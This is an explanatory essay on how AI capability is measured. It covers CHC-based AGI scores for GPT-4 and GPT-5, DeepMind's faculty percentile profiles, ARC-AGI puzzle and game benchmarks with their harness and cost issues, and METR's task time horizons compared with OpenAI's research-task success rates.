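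## Scoring AI against a list of human abilities

If a superintelligence has to surpass people in virtually all domains of interest, testing for one requires a list of those domains. Psychologists have a list of human abilities based on more than a century of mental testing. *A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) uses it to score the language models GPT-4 at 27% and GPT-5 at 57%, where 100% means AGI. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, 2026), from Google DeepMind, uses a different list and proposes reporting a separate result for each ability, without a total.

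### The Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory

The Cattell-Horn-Carroll (CHC) theory is named after the psychologists Raymond Cattell, John Horn and John Carroll. It is based on factor analysis, a statistical method for finding test scores that rise and fall together. Suppose a thousand people take two vocabulary tests and two tests of mentally rotating shapes. People who do well on any one test will tend to do well on the others, but the two vocabulary scores will be especially strongly correlated, and so will the two rotation scores. A factor analyst would explain this pattern with one general factor behind all four tests and two narrower factors, one verbal and one spatial.

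CHC has the same structure on a larger scale. General intelligence, or g, is at the top. Below it are the broad abilities, such as fluid reasoning (solving unfamiliar problems), short-term memory and processing speed. The current version has about 16 of these, according to *Evidence of interrelated cognitive-like capabilities in large language models* (Ilić and Gignac, 2023). At the bottom are dozens of narrow abilities, such as remembering which name goes with which face. Nearly all the major intelligence tests that psychologists give to one person at a time now follow this scheme.

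Factor analysis can only find abilities on which people differ. If every adult did a task equally well, their scores on it couldn't correlate with anything. An AI might fail at that kind of task, and a list taken from CHC wouldn't include it.

### How *A Definition of AGI* awards points

Hendrycks and colleagues, who include the CHC theorist Kevin McGrew, define AGI as AI that matches or exceeds a well-educated adult in both the range of its mental abilities and its skill at each. They chose ten domains, most of them close to CHC's broad abilities, and gave each 10 points out of 100. They divided each domain into narrower abilities worth a few points each.

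Most of the points depend on pass marks. A model gets both points for arithmetic if it solves more than 95% of a set of school word problems. It gets one point for science if it earns the top grade in one of the American Advanced Placement exams in physics, chemistry and biology, and two points if it does so in at least two. For induction, Hendrycks and colleagues compare the model with people on Raven's matrices, in which the test-taker works out which shape completes a pattern. A result below the human median earns nothing, the 50th to 90th percentile earns one point, and anything higher earns two. The model does the puzzles once as pictures and once as verbal descriptions, for a maximum of four points.

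Graders are also supposed to check that a model hasn't memorised the answers, for example by rewording the questions. For many abilities, they have only a description and a few examples to work from, and Hendrycks and colleagues accept that different graders may reach different totals.

| Domain (10 points each) | GPT-4 | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | 6 | 10 |
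| Mathematics | 4 | 10 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | 2 | 4 |
| Long-term memory storage | 0 | 0 |
| Long-term memory retrieval | 4 | 4 |
| Visual processing | 0 | 4 |
| Auditory processing | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | 3 | 3 |
| Total | 27 | 57 |

To test long-term memory storage, the grader shows the model something new, such as a list of 10 to 20 words or a 3,000-word story. The grader then starts a new session, because a language model can access anything in its current one, and asks about the material after the equivalent of 48 hours of other experience. Neither model had any appreciable long-term storage, since using a model doesn't change its weights.

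Users can work around this by pasting everything the model needs into each session. Hendrycks and colleagues call such workarounds "capability contortions", and argue that they are expensive and won't work for tasks that build on weeks of experience. The models scored low on memory retrieval for a different reason. Both could quickly produce ideas and words from what they had learned in training, but they often made up facts, so they received none of the four points for accuracy.

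GPT-5 dates from August 2025, and developers have released much stronger models since. In August 2026, Hendrycks and colleagues still listed only GPT-4 and GPT-5 on the definition's website. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, gives GPT-4 a score of 126 on its index of general capability and Claude Fable 5, released in June 2026, a score of 162. That is clear progress, but the index isn't a percentage of human level, so we can't use it to work out how far above 57% a newer model would score.

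### DeepMind's comparison with a sample of people

Burnell and colleagues list ten faculties. Eight are basic: perception, generation (producing text, speech or actions), attention, learning, memory, reasoning, metacognition (monitoring and controlling one's own thinking) and executive functions such as planning. The other two, problem solving and social cognition, require several of the basic faculties at once. The list draws on brain imaging, studies of patients and laboratory experiments, so it can include abilities that hardly vary between healthy adults.

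The testing protocol has three stages. First, evaluators give the AI a wide range of tasks for each faculty. The tasks should be private, so that the AI can't have trained on the answers, and an independent party should check the tasks and results. Second, a large sample of people does the same tasks with the same instructions and tools. The sample should be representative of adults who have at least finished secondary school. Third, the evaluators work out what percentage of the sample the AI outperforms on each faculty.

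The result is a profile of ten percentiles, with no pass mark for AGI. The profile keeps information that a pass mark discards. Under Hendrycks and colleagues' rule for Raven's matrices, for example, a model at the 49th percentile gets no points, while models at the 50th and 89th percentiles get the same score.

Burnell and colleagues suggest that a system below the median on any faculty would probably struggle with some real-world tasks. They suggest that a system above the median on all ten would match at least half the sample, and one at the 99th percentile on all ten would match almost anyone in it.

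Few people score above the median on every faculty, because many who are in the top half for one faculty are in the bottom half for another. If the ten faculties were unrelated, only one person in 1,024 (2^10) would be above the median on all of them. But human abilities tend to go together. If scores follow a bell curve and every pair of faculties has a correlation of 0.5, which is about the average between human ability tests, the figure is one person in 11. A system that only just passed the median on all ten would therefore meet a standard that about 90% of people do not.

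So far this is only a plan. Burnell and colleagues show profiles for three hypothetical systems but none for a real one, and they acknowledge large gaps in the available tests for metacognition, attention, learning and social cognition.

The two frameworks could also give the same software very different scores for memory. Suppose an AI product saves notes after each conversation and searches them before the next one. Burnell and colleagues would test the whole product, including its built-in tools, because they care how well it keeps track of information, not how it does so. The product could do well on that test but score zero under Hendrycks and colleagues, who require graders to turn off external tools during the memory tests and might regard the notes as another contortion. Neither approach is wrong, but a definition has to specify which one it uses. Burnell and colleagues add that the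 people in the sample should have the same tools as the AI, since a history test doesn't measure a person's memory if they can search the internet while taking it.

### Two profiles with the same total

A total score can hide complete failure in some domains. A system that scores 8 out of 10 in each of ten domains has a total of 80, and so does one that scores 10 in eight domains and 0 in the other two. If the two zeros are for reasoning and long-term memory, the second system can't solve new problems or retain what it learns from one day to the next. For this reason, Hendrycks and colleagues recommend publishing the score for each domain along with the total.

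Fourati (2025), in *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI*, proposes a total that penalises weak domains. It uses the generalised mean

M(p) = [(s₁^p + s₂^p + … + sₙ^p) / n]^(1/p)

where the s terms are the n domain scores and p sets how far a strong domain can make up for a weak one. With p = 1, this is the ordinary average. As p approaches 0, it becomes the geometric mean, which multiplies the n scores together and takes the nth root. With p = −1 it is the harmonic mean, which is stricter still, and as p falls further it approaches the lowest single score.

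The system with ten equal scores gets 80% for any value of p. The uneven system gets 80% at p = 1, 64% at p = 0.5 and 0% at p = 0, where the formula multiplies the scores together and a single zero makes the result zero.

Fourati's final score is the average of M(p) over all values of p from −1 to 1. This lowers GPT-5's score from 58% to 24% (the 58% Fourati used is one point above the current total) and GPT-4's from 27% to 7%. GPT-5 still has to rank above GPT-4, because it did at least as well in every domain.

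But the choice of average can change the ranking when each model has its own strengths. Fourati also compared models on 17 benchmarks, including exams, programming tasks and visual puzzles. OpenAI's GPT-5.1 beats Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 by 58.2 to 56.5 on the ordinary average of these scores, but loses by 39.7 to 42.3 on the geometric mean. The main reason is a single test of understanding what is on a computer screen, on which GPT-5.1 scored 3.5 and Claude 36.2. Without that test, GPT-5.1 leads on the geometric mean too, by about 46 to 43. Google's Gemini 3 Pro, which beat both models on 16 of the 17 benchmarks, comes first on both averages.

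Fourati argues that a mind, like a complex engineered system, is limited by its weakest part. This is true of some tasks. An assistant with no long-term memory can't manage a year-long project, however good its mathematics is, but it can still prove a theorem in an afternoon. Penalizing low scores this way also gives strange results for people. Someone who was born deaf and scored zero for auditory processing would have a geometric mean of zero, even with full marks in the other nine domains. The ordinary average of 90% seems to describe that person's intelligence much better.

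The size of the penalty also depends on arbitrary choices. To keep GPT-5's zero for memory storage from making its geometric mean zero, Fourati replaced the zero with a millionth of full marks, which gives a mean of 16%. A billionth would give about 8%. The penalty also depends on how finely the domains are divided. GPT-5 scores 70% for on-the-spot reasoning but got no credit for adapting to unannounced rule changes. Taking the geometric mean of the separate reasoning abilities lowers the domain score to 19%, or to about 5% if they all have equal weight.

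Versions of GPT-5 scored between 10% and 18% on ARC-AGI-2, a set of difficult visual puzzles. Fourati cites these results as evidence for the stricter score of 24%, which is closer to them than 58% is. This is weak evidence, because the puzzles' creators could have raised or lowered the results by choosing easier or harder puzzles.

The choice of average doesn't affect the definition of AGI, because a system needs full marks in every domain to score 100% on any of these averages. It matters for claims about partial progress, such as that GPT-5 is "57% of the way to AGI". The profile supports the more limited claim that GPT-5 passed nearly all the tests in three domains and none in one.

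### Measurement invariance

Both frameworks assume that a test measures the same ability in an AI as in a person. Psychologists call this measurement invariance. *Challenging the Validity of Personality Tests for Large Language Models* (2023) defines it with the equation

F(x | w, v) = F(x | w)

where x is a test score, w is the underlying ability or trait, v is the population, and F is the distribution of scores. The equation means that once we know someone's ability, knowing which population they belong to tells us nothing more about how they are likely to score.

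Suppose people's scores on a test equal 20 + 0.6 × ability, while language models' scores equal 50 + 0.3 × ability, perhaps because the models saw similar questions in training. If a person and a model both score 65, the person's ability is 75 and the model's is 50, so equal scores don't mean equal ability. Giving both the same questions under fair conditions wouldn't solve this problem.

Most of the direct evidence comes from personality and attitude tests. *Challenging the Validity of Personality Tests for Large Language Models* concludes that human personality tests fail this requirement when language models take them. *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report--Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* (2026) recounts that the three models in that study tended to agree with both a statement and its opposite, and that their answers didn't group into the five traits psychologists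 find in people. In *Do Psychometric Tests Work for Large Language Models?*, Jung, Lutz and colleagues (2025) gave 17 models human tests of sexism, racism and morality. The scores didn't match how the models behaved in practical tasks, and sometimes models with better scores behaved worse.

Ability tests may work better, because they have right answers and a model can't pass one by agreeing with everything. But GPT-5's results give some reason for doubt. It got full marks for transcribing speech and none for phonetic coding, which includes judging whether two made-up words rhyme. A hearing person who can write down a lecture can nearly always judge rhymes too. So a score on one auditory test apparently predicts scores on the others much less well in GPT-5 than in people.

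Similarly, Hendrycks and colleagues point out that tests like Raven's matrices are among the best predictors of people's performance on other mental tests, but may not be for AI. They therefore gave reasoning no more weight than any other domain. Equal weighting is sensible, but it doesn't make the test invariant across people and AI. It is safer to read each score as a record of which tasks the AI can do, without assuming it has the other abilities that people who can do those tasks usually have.

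### A general factor across language models

Researchers have asked whether AI has something like g. They treat each model as a test-taker and check whether models that do well on one benchmark also do well on the rest.

Ilić and Gignac analysed 591 language models on 12 tests of knowledge, reading, mathematics and reasoning. Scores on every pair of tests were positively correlated, with an average correlation of 0.73, compared with 0.45 to 0.50 in people. A general factor explained 66% of the differences in scores, while in people it typically explains 40% to 50%. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) reports a general factor that explained 75% of the differences among 156 models on ten benchmarks.

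*The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (Krakauer, 2026) examines how the factor changed over time. The factor explained 90% of the differences in scores among 19 models on five benchmarks. On a set of four benchmarks, it explained 92% for models released between March 2023 and March 2024, but only 64% for those released from September 2024, when developers began selling models that reason at length before answering. This might mean that models are becoming more specialised, but the earlier group had eight models and the later one had four, far too few to be sure.

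The general factor in these studies is a real statistical pattern, but it need not have the same cause as g in people. One alternative explanation is that newer models are better at everything, just as shoe size correlates with vocabulary among children aged 4 to 14 because both increase with age. When Krakauer removed the effect of release date, the general factor in the 19 models fell from 90% to 77%, so release date explains part of the pattern but not most of it.

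Models are also less independent of one another than people in a study usually are. Many learned from the same internet text, and developers often make a new model by adjusting an existing one. Ilić and Gignac started with 3,862 models and removed more than 3,000, mostly because they were too similar to others. Developers also aim for high scores on well-known benchmarks, which could raise a model's scores on several of them together.

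None of Ilić and Gignac's 12 tests covered spatial ability, and a narrower set of tests tends to produce a stronger general factor. For this reason they avoided the term "artificial general intelligence". They also left open whether the factor reflects intelligence or achievement, meaning what the models learned in training.

A general factor describes how models differ from one another, so even a very strong one wouldn't show that a model was good at everything. A group of uniformly weak models could have one. A general factor also can't include an ability that every model lacks. GPT-4 and GPT-5 both scored zero for long-term memory storage, and if every model in a study scored zero, that test would have no correlation with any other. The study could then find a nearly perfect general factor and miss the models' most serious weakness.

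### What the lists leave out

Hendrycks and colleagues exclude physical skills and touch because they want to measure the mind rather than the quality of a robot's hands. Burnell and colleagues include motor control as a form of generation but leave touch and smell for later versions. These exclusions are reasonable for a definition of cognitive ability, but they mean that a system could score 100% on the Hendrycks list and still be unable to do physical tasks such as changing a tyre.

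Both lists are worse at measuring judgement that people develop over years. In Hendrycks and colleagues' memory tests, the longest delays are about a week. Their example of a planning task is a 14-day trip to three European cities with limited flights, and all of planning is worth one point, the same as moving a mouse pointer quickly and accurately. A good manager may need several years to find out whether hiring someone or closing a factory was a mistake, so no short test can show whether an AI would learn from decisions like these.

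The ability to work with other people is also hard to test with short questions. In one example from Hendrycks and colleagues, the AI must say whether a shopper who picks up a sealed can of crisps knows that the crisps inside are mouldy. Understanding that the shopper doesn't know is part of social intelligence, but a colleague also has to earn trust, settle disputes and notice when someone is too embarrassed to ask for help. DeepMind lists social cognition as a separate faculty, but it is one of the faculties for which good tests are scarce.

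IQ scores help predict people's job performance, but Burnell and colleagues acknowledge that researchers have yet to establish how an AI's scores on the ten faculties relate to its performance in real work. Until they do, an employer can't infer much from a high score about how well the AI will do tasks that the test left out. Burnell and colleagues also want separate tests of an AI's speed and of its propensities, such as its willingness to take risks, because a profile of abilities doesn't show how an AI will tend to use them.

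### A scale that ends at the human level

Every test has a ceiling above which better performance no longer raises the score. Hendrycks and colleagues set theirs at the level of a highly proficient, well-educated adult because they wanted to define AGI. GPT-5 already has full marks in mathematics, where the hardest questions are at the level of school competitions and undergraduate courses. A model that could also produce a computer-checked proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, as Claude did in 2026, would still get 10 out of 10. Similarly, a model gets one point for reading speed whether it reads slightly faster than people or a thousand times faster.

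Like an IQ score, a percentile can't go beyond the highest-ranked person, so an AI that narrowly beats everyone in DeepMind's human sample gets the same percentile as one that beats them by a huge margin. Evaluators could report raw scores instead, but these would show the difference only if the test had tasks too hard for the best people in the sample.

The lists can still help define superintelligence by specifying which abilities it must include. Someone would then have to specify how far it must exceed human performance and find tests that work above the best human level. Hendrycks and colleagues instead use Bostrom's definition of superintelligence and give no score for it.

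No score on the scale could indicate superintelligence. An AI with no long-term memory storage could surpass every living expert in the other nine domains and still score no more than 90%. Another could score 100% without outperforming a highly proficient adult at anything.

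## Measuring AI by the effort a task costs a human

A test of separate abilities shows which kinds of task an AI can do, but not how fast it learns an unfamiliar one or how big a job it can finish. Two well-known measures use human effort to assess these. ARC-AGI, which began with the coloured-grid puzzles o3 attempted, now compares the number of moves an AI needs in an unfamiliar game with the number people need. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, measures the length of a task by how long it takes a skilled person, then estimates the length at which an AI succeeds half the time.

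OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, scored 99.9% on the newest ARC-AGI games. METR measures the length of task a model can complete by how long the task takes a person, and its figure for Astra is reportedly about a working week. But OpenAI's agents complete slightly less than half of the research tasks that take a person two to four hours, so completing a week-long METR task is very different from doing a week of ordinary work.

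### Intelligence as efficient learning

François Chollet, who created ARC-AGI, set out the idea behind it in *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019). He argued that skill alone is poor evidence of intelligence, because a developer can buy almost any skill with enough training data. He therefore defined intelligence as efficiency in acquiring new skills. In simplified form, his formula averages this quantity over a range of tasks:

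(skill × generalisation difficulty) / (priors + experience)

Priors are what the system knew before it began to learn the task, and experience is the information it takes in while learning. Generalisation difficulty rises as the final test becomes less like anything the system has encountered. Suppose two programs become equally strong at a new board game, one after 100 games and the other after 10 million. If they started with the same knowledge, the first is far more intelligent by this definition.

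Chollet defined these quantities in terms of the lengths of programs, as Legg and Hutter did, so nobody can calculate them exactly. ARC-AGI is a practical substitute. It is meant to hold priors and experience constant, so that any difference in skill reflects a difference in efficiency. The puzzles require only basic knowledge that nearly everyone has, such as that objects persist and that shapes can be symmetrical, and each comes with only a few examples.

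In one early puzzle, each example shows a black grid with some green outlines, followed by the same grid after a change. Black squares completely enclosed by a green outline have turned yellow, while outlines with a gap are still empty. The player then gets a new grid and has to produce the changed version without being told the rule. The next puzzle has a different rule, so knowing this one doesn't help.

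### The first two versions

People take about 30 seconds to solve a puzzle from ARC-AGI-1, a benchmark released in 2019. According to the ARC Prize Foundation's *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), the winning entry in the first competition, in 2020, solved about 20% of the puzzles by searching through a huge number of combinations of ready-made operations. Language models did badly for years, even as developers made them larger. The breakthrough came in late 2024 with OpenAI's o1 and o3, which reason at length before answering.

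ARC-AGI-2 followed in March 2025. Its puzzles still used grids but required several steps of reasoning, and people needed about 300 seconds for each one. The best competition entry that year scored 24%.

AI systems have largely solved both versions. In July 2026, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 scored 97.5% on the first and 90.4% on the second, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol*. In December, Yi-Chia Chen won the series' first Grand Prize with a system that ran offline and scored 91.25% on hidden puzzles, according to EconoTimes' *Chen's ARC-AGI System Records 91.25% in Offline Puzzle Test* (2026).

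Such scores are weaker evidence of efficient learning than they would have been in 2019. A developer can have a model invent similar puzzles, solve them and check the answers, then train it on the correct solutions, repeating the process millions of times. The Foundation suspects that something like this happened, intentionally or not. It gave Google's Gemini 3 grids of numbers without saying which colour each number stood for. The model still named the right colours, so it had probably seen a lot of ARC-AGI data.

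By Chollet's formula, a model that has practised on a million similar puzzles is less intelligent than one that gets the same score without practice. But ARC-AGI reports only the score. To calculate how efficiently a model learned, a tester would need to know what was in its training data, which developers mostly keep secret.

### Games without instructions

ARC-AGI-3, released in March 2026, consists of 135 small games played on a 64-by-64 grid. Nobody tells the player the rules, the goal or what the controls do. In one game, the player has to rotate a bucket and pour paint from it to copy a picture in the corner of the screen. According to The Decoder's *Even the latest AI models make three systematic reasoning errors*, Claude Opus 4.7 had identified the action that rotated the bucket by its fourth move and the one that poured the paint by its sixth, but it never worked out that it had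 to line up the bucket before pouring.

The score for each level compares the AI's number of actions with a human's:

S = (h / a)²

where h is the human number and a is the AI's. If people need 10 actions and the AI needs 20, the AI scores 25%. If it needs 100, it scores 1%. Squaring the ratio penalises an AI that tries everything until something works. The Foundation also stops the AI once it has used five times the human number of actions, when the level could earn no more than 4% anyway.

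Later levels count for more, because they require what the player learned in earlier ones. In a game with five levels, the first is worth 1/15 of the total and the last is worth 5/15. An AI that finishes only the first four can therefore get at most 10/15, or 67%.

For each game, the human number comes from ten members of the public who saw it for the first time at a test centre in San Francisco. For each level, the Foundation ranks the players who finished it by number of actions and uses the middle player's count (or the higher of the middle two). At launch, it used the second-best of the ten players, according to The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans*. If the second-best player took 10 actions and the middle one took 14, an AI that took 20 would score 25% under the old rule and 49% under the new one.

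The Foundation describes the games as 100% solvable by humans, meaning that at least two of the ten testers completed each one. A person who picked a game at random might well fail it. The human baseline for each level also excludes testers who gave up on it, so AI is compared with people who succeeded, a higher standard than the average member of the public.

### From under 1% to 99.9% in six months

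At the launch, the best models scored less than 1%. The table shows how quickly this changed.

| System | Date in 2026 | How it ran | Score on ARC-AGI-3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | May | official setup | 0.43% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | summer | official setup | 7.8% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | summer | OpenAI's settings | 38.3% |
| Claude Opus 5 | July | official setup | 30.2% |
| GPT-6 Astra | September | Standard harness | 62.7% |
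| GPT-6 Astra | September | Provider Adapter harness | 99.9% |
| Tufa Labs' competition entry | December | offline, one graphics chip, nine hours | 72.56% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | December | Provider Adapter harness | 100% |

The December results come from Faisal (2026), in *ARC Prize 2026*. *Transforming Integer Grids to Spatial Intuition* (2026) lists the competition limits and contrasts them with the unlimited time that the large commercial models get.

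A harness is the software that connects a model to the game. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* explains that the Standard harness carries forward only the notes the model chooses to keep. The Provider Adapter harness preserves the model's earlier reasoning and condenses it when the conversation gets long. GPT-5.6 Sol, which lost its reasoning after every action in the official setup, gained from a similar change.

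Harnesses warrant suspicion. The Foundation tested a harness that Duke University researchers had built using a few of the public games. With it, Claude Opus 4.6 went from 0% to 97.1% on one game but stayed at 0% on another. The higher score reflected the researchers' understanding of the games as well as the model's.

In The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*, Chollet accepts general-purpose settings that any customer can use, as long as testers report the settings and the cost, but he rejects harnesses designed for the benchmark. That distinction seems right, and 99.9% is probably the fairer of Astra's two scores, because the human testers didn't have to forget their reasoning after each move.

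The score counts only actions in the game, so it leaves out the cost of the computation the AI does between them, which is unlimited. Astra's score of 99.9% on the 55 private games cost $18,817, or about $340 per game. The Foundation paid its human testers $115 to $140 for a session of about nine games, plus $5 for each game they solved, which comes to about $20 per game if they solved every one. At that rate, Astra cost about 17 times as much as people did, though it needed no more moves.

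More thinking can lower the total cost. In the Standard harness, Astra scored 38.6% for $48,090 at medium effort and 62.7% for $26,098 at maximum effort. With better plans it made fewer moves, so the tester had to call it less often. ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Leaderboard* plots scores against cost, on the grounds that true intelligence means solving problems efficiently. On earlier versions of the benchmark, *The ARC of Progress towards AGI* (2026) found systems of similar accuracy whose efficiency differed by a factor of more than a thousand.

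### What the games measure

Astra used fewer actions than the median tester on 96% of levels. It turned unfamiliar games into sets of logical rules and invented its own shorthand for planning moves. The private games deliberately differ from the public ones, so it can't have done this by remembering public solutions. This is strong evidence that a language model can learn a new game about as efficiently as people do, at least when efficiency is measured by actions and thinking isn't counted.

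It is less clear how far this applies to other kinds of task. Developers had known the format of ARC-AGI-3 for months when Opus 5 appeared. The Decoder compares Opus 5's result with its result on Witness, a private set of puzzle games by Guanghan Ning, where it improved much less over its predecessor, Opus 4.8. Opus 5 stated the hidden rules of a game with common mechanics before its first move, but it did worse than Opus 4.8 on a game that combined rules in a less familiar way. Ning thinks this is consistent with a model that has trained on games of the same genre. Aguilera Briones also worries that the whole ARC-AGI series may measure aptitude for one class of puzzle.

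People also see a picture, while a model normally gets a grid of numbers. *Transforming Integer Grids to Spatial Intuition* concludes that results on ARC-AGI-3 depend on perception rather than planning. The Foundation disagrees, because Opus 4.6 was given the same grids of numbers when it scored 97.1% with the Duke harness. But that harness let the model run its own code on the record of the game, which could have made up for poor perception. If perception is the problem, the low scores in the spring were partly due to how testers presented the games, much as the elephants' failures were partly due to the small mirrors.

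The latest ARC-AGI-3 scoring caps each level at 115% and a whole game at 100%, so an AI that needed a tenth as many moves as people would get the same total as one that just matched them. The Foundation introduced the cap to stop a lucky shortcut from distorting the average. The cap makes sense for detecting human-level learning, but it means ARC-AGI-3 cannot measure anything beyond that.

### METR's time horizon

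The median attempt at an ARC-AGI-3 game lasted 7.4 minutes. Much paid work takes hours or weeks, and an AI can be good at short tasks but lose track of what it is doing in long ones. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) introduced the 50% time horizon, which is the length of task, in human working time, that an AI completes with a 50% success rate.

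METR's tasks mainly involve software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. The original set had 170 tasks, including 66 short ones written for it, and METR (2026) expanded it to 228 in January. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* compares a typical long task to debugging a complex system in which each repair reveals a new problem. A thousand one-hour mathematics problems don't make a thousand-hour task, because a thousand people could each solve one.

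To find out how long a task takes a human, METR pays professionals to attempt it. They have about five years of relevant experience on average, and they generally get the same instructions and tools as the AI. METR takes the geometric mean of the times from successful attempts. If one person finishes in 2 hours and another in 8, the task counts as a 4-hour task (√(2 × 8) = 4). For tasks without reliable timings, METR uses experts' estimates.

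The AI attempts each task six times. METR then fits a logistic curve, an S-shaped curve that turns the length of a task into a probability of success:

p = 1 / (1 + e^(−b × log₂(H / t)))

Here t is the human time, H is the 50% horizon and b is the slope, which determines how fast success falls each time the task length doubles. When t equals H, the logarithm is zero and p is 50%.

Suppose an AI has a 50% horizon of 8 hours and a slope of 0.6. An 80% chance of success means odds of four to one, so b × log₂(H / t) has to equal the natural logarithm of 4, which is about 1.39. Dividing by 0.6 gives 2.31 doublings, and

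8 hours / 2^2.31 ≈ 1.6 hours

The AI is therefore 80% reliable only on tasks a fifth as long as its headline figure. On the same curve, it is 99% reliable only on tasks that take a human about two and a half minutes. METR doesn't report 99% horizons because measuring them would require many more very short tasks, and a few broken tasks could spoil the result.

The 80% figure also depends on the shape of the curve. *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025) considers a simpler model in which an AI has the same chance of failing in every minute of a task. Under this model, an AI with a 50% horizon of 8 hours would have an 80% horizon of 2.6 hours, more than 1.5 times what the logistic curve gives.

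An AI's success rate on individual tasks at its 50% horizon can be far above or below 50%. GPT-5's horizon was about 2 hours 17 minutes. On tasks that took people between 90 minutes and 3 hours, GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third and had mixed results on the rest. The time a task takes people therefore leaves out much of what makes it hard for an AI.

### A horizon of about a working week

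When Kwa and colleagues introduced the time horizon measure, OpenAI's o3 had a horizon of about 110 minutes, and horizons had doubled about every seven months since 2019. By the end of 2025, Claude Opus 4.5 had reached a horizon of 4 hours 50 minutes, according to AXRP's *47 - David Rein on METR Time Horizons* (2026).

The error bars were wide. With the original tasks, the upper bound for Opus 4.5 was about 21 hours, or 4.4 times the estimate. With the expanded set, it was 2.3 times the estimate. That set had 31 tasks of eight hours or longer, but METR had timed people on only five of them. The estimates also depend on the statistical method. In March, METR (2026) explained that correcting a modelling mistake had lowered recent models' horizons by up to 20%.

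By May 2026 METR's tasks were too short to measure the best models reliably. METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview to its results and warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable. If an AI succeeds at most of the longest tasks, the task length at which it would fail half the time is longer than any in the set, and METR has to extrapolate it from the shape of the curve. METR could still tell that such a model was better than GPT-5, but not which of two such models was better.

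METR released an updated set on 20 November, adding much longer tasks and more open-ended ones. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) describes the update. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that models such as GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week (roughly 40 hours), and that horizons are doubling every 3.6 months. The old set could not measure horizons nearly that long, so the one-week figure depends heavily on the new tasks. At this level, a difference of a few hours between two models is not very meaningful.

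The new set also tests judgement. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and that its staff considered none of them useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. A program can't check the answers to either task, so it is harder for developers to train models on these tasks.

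### Research tasks at OpenAI

OpenAI has published similar figures for real work. Its *Research acceleration* (November 2026) estimates that the company's agents completed 46% of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and 35% of those that would take four to eight.

METR's logistic curve can turn these percentages into rough time horizons. On a logarithmic scale, the midpoints of the two ranges are about 2.8 and 5.7 hours. A curve through the two October results has a slope of 0.46. The table also shows the same calculation for March.

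| | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Success on tasks of 2 to 4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| Success on tasks of 4 to 8 hours | 13% | 35% |
| Implied 50% horizon | 51 minutes | 2.2 hours |
| Implied 80% horizon | 13 minutes | 16 minutes |

A curve through two points is crude, and the 80% figures lie far outside the range of the data. Still, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam also gets about 16 minutes for OpenAI, after allowing for ambiguous or unsolvable tasks, and about 9 minutes for Google. He calculates that estimates based on METR's benchmark are 33 times too long for OpenAI's work and 41 times too long for Google's.

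Naam also argues that AI is improving much more slowly at real work than the benchmark suggests. The table supports this at 80% reliability, where the horizon hardly changed. But the 50% horizon grew 2.6-fold in seven months, doubling about every five months, which isn't much slower than METR's trend. OpenAI's agents seem to have become much better at long tasks without becoming much more dependable on short ones, so the rate of progress depends on how much reliability the user needs.

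OpenAI's data have a weakness that METR's don't, because researchers choose which tasks to give an agent. The company warned that changes in those choices might explain part of the improvement, as Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la mitad de las tareas* (2026) reports. Even if the agents stayed the same, their success rate would rise if researchers learned to stop giving them hopeless tasks and fall if researchers started assigning harder ones.

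The results also varied greatly by type of work, so even within one company, a single time horizon would hide differences a manager would want to know about. Agents succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs, 35% of those that involved launching them and 25% of those that involved writing the code that serves models to users. TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* also reports success rates of 69% for communication and 58% for analysis.

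### What an hour of human work measures

Part of the gap between METR's results and OpenAI's comes from whose completion times are used to measure the tasks. METR's professionals start with little or no knowledge of the project, so METR recommends thinking of a two-hour task as something a new hire or freelancer could do in two hours. Naam cites an estimate that an expert in the field could be up to ten times faster. If experts were ten times faster, an AI with an 8-hour horizon based on freelancers' times would have a 48-minute horizon based on experts' times on the same tasks.

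METR thinks its timings are probably too long for this reason. But it also counts only successful attempts, which makes the timings shorter. If one person finishes a task in 4 hours and two others give up after 8, METR counts it as a 4-hour task.

METR's tasks are also tidier than most work, with clear instructions and results that a computer can mark. METR found that AI agents did worse on messier tasks, and their performance dropped substantially when people judged the work as a whole instead of running automatic checks. For these reasons, METR rejects the idea that an AI with an 8-hour horizon could automate every job. It expects horizons across all economically valuable tasks to vary by several orders of magnitude.

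Even on METR's tasks, doubling the human time doesn't always make a task harder by the same amount. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 AIs without assuming that each doubling adds equal difficulty. They found that difficulty for the AIs hardly rose between 2 and 30 minutes of human time, but rose steadily on either side of that range. Going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases.

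Time has a true zero, so a 10-hour task takes people twice as long as a 5-hour one. An AI's horizon expresses its ability in hours, a familiar unit, but this doesn't imply that an AI with a 10-hour horizon is twice as capable as one with a 5-hour horizon, or even that going from 5 to 10 hours is as large a gain in ability as going from 10 to 20.

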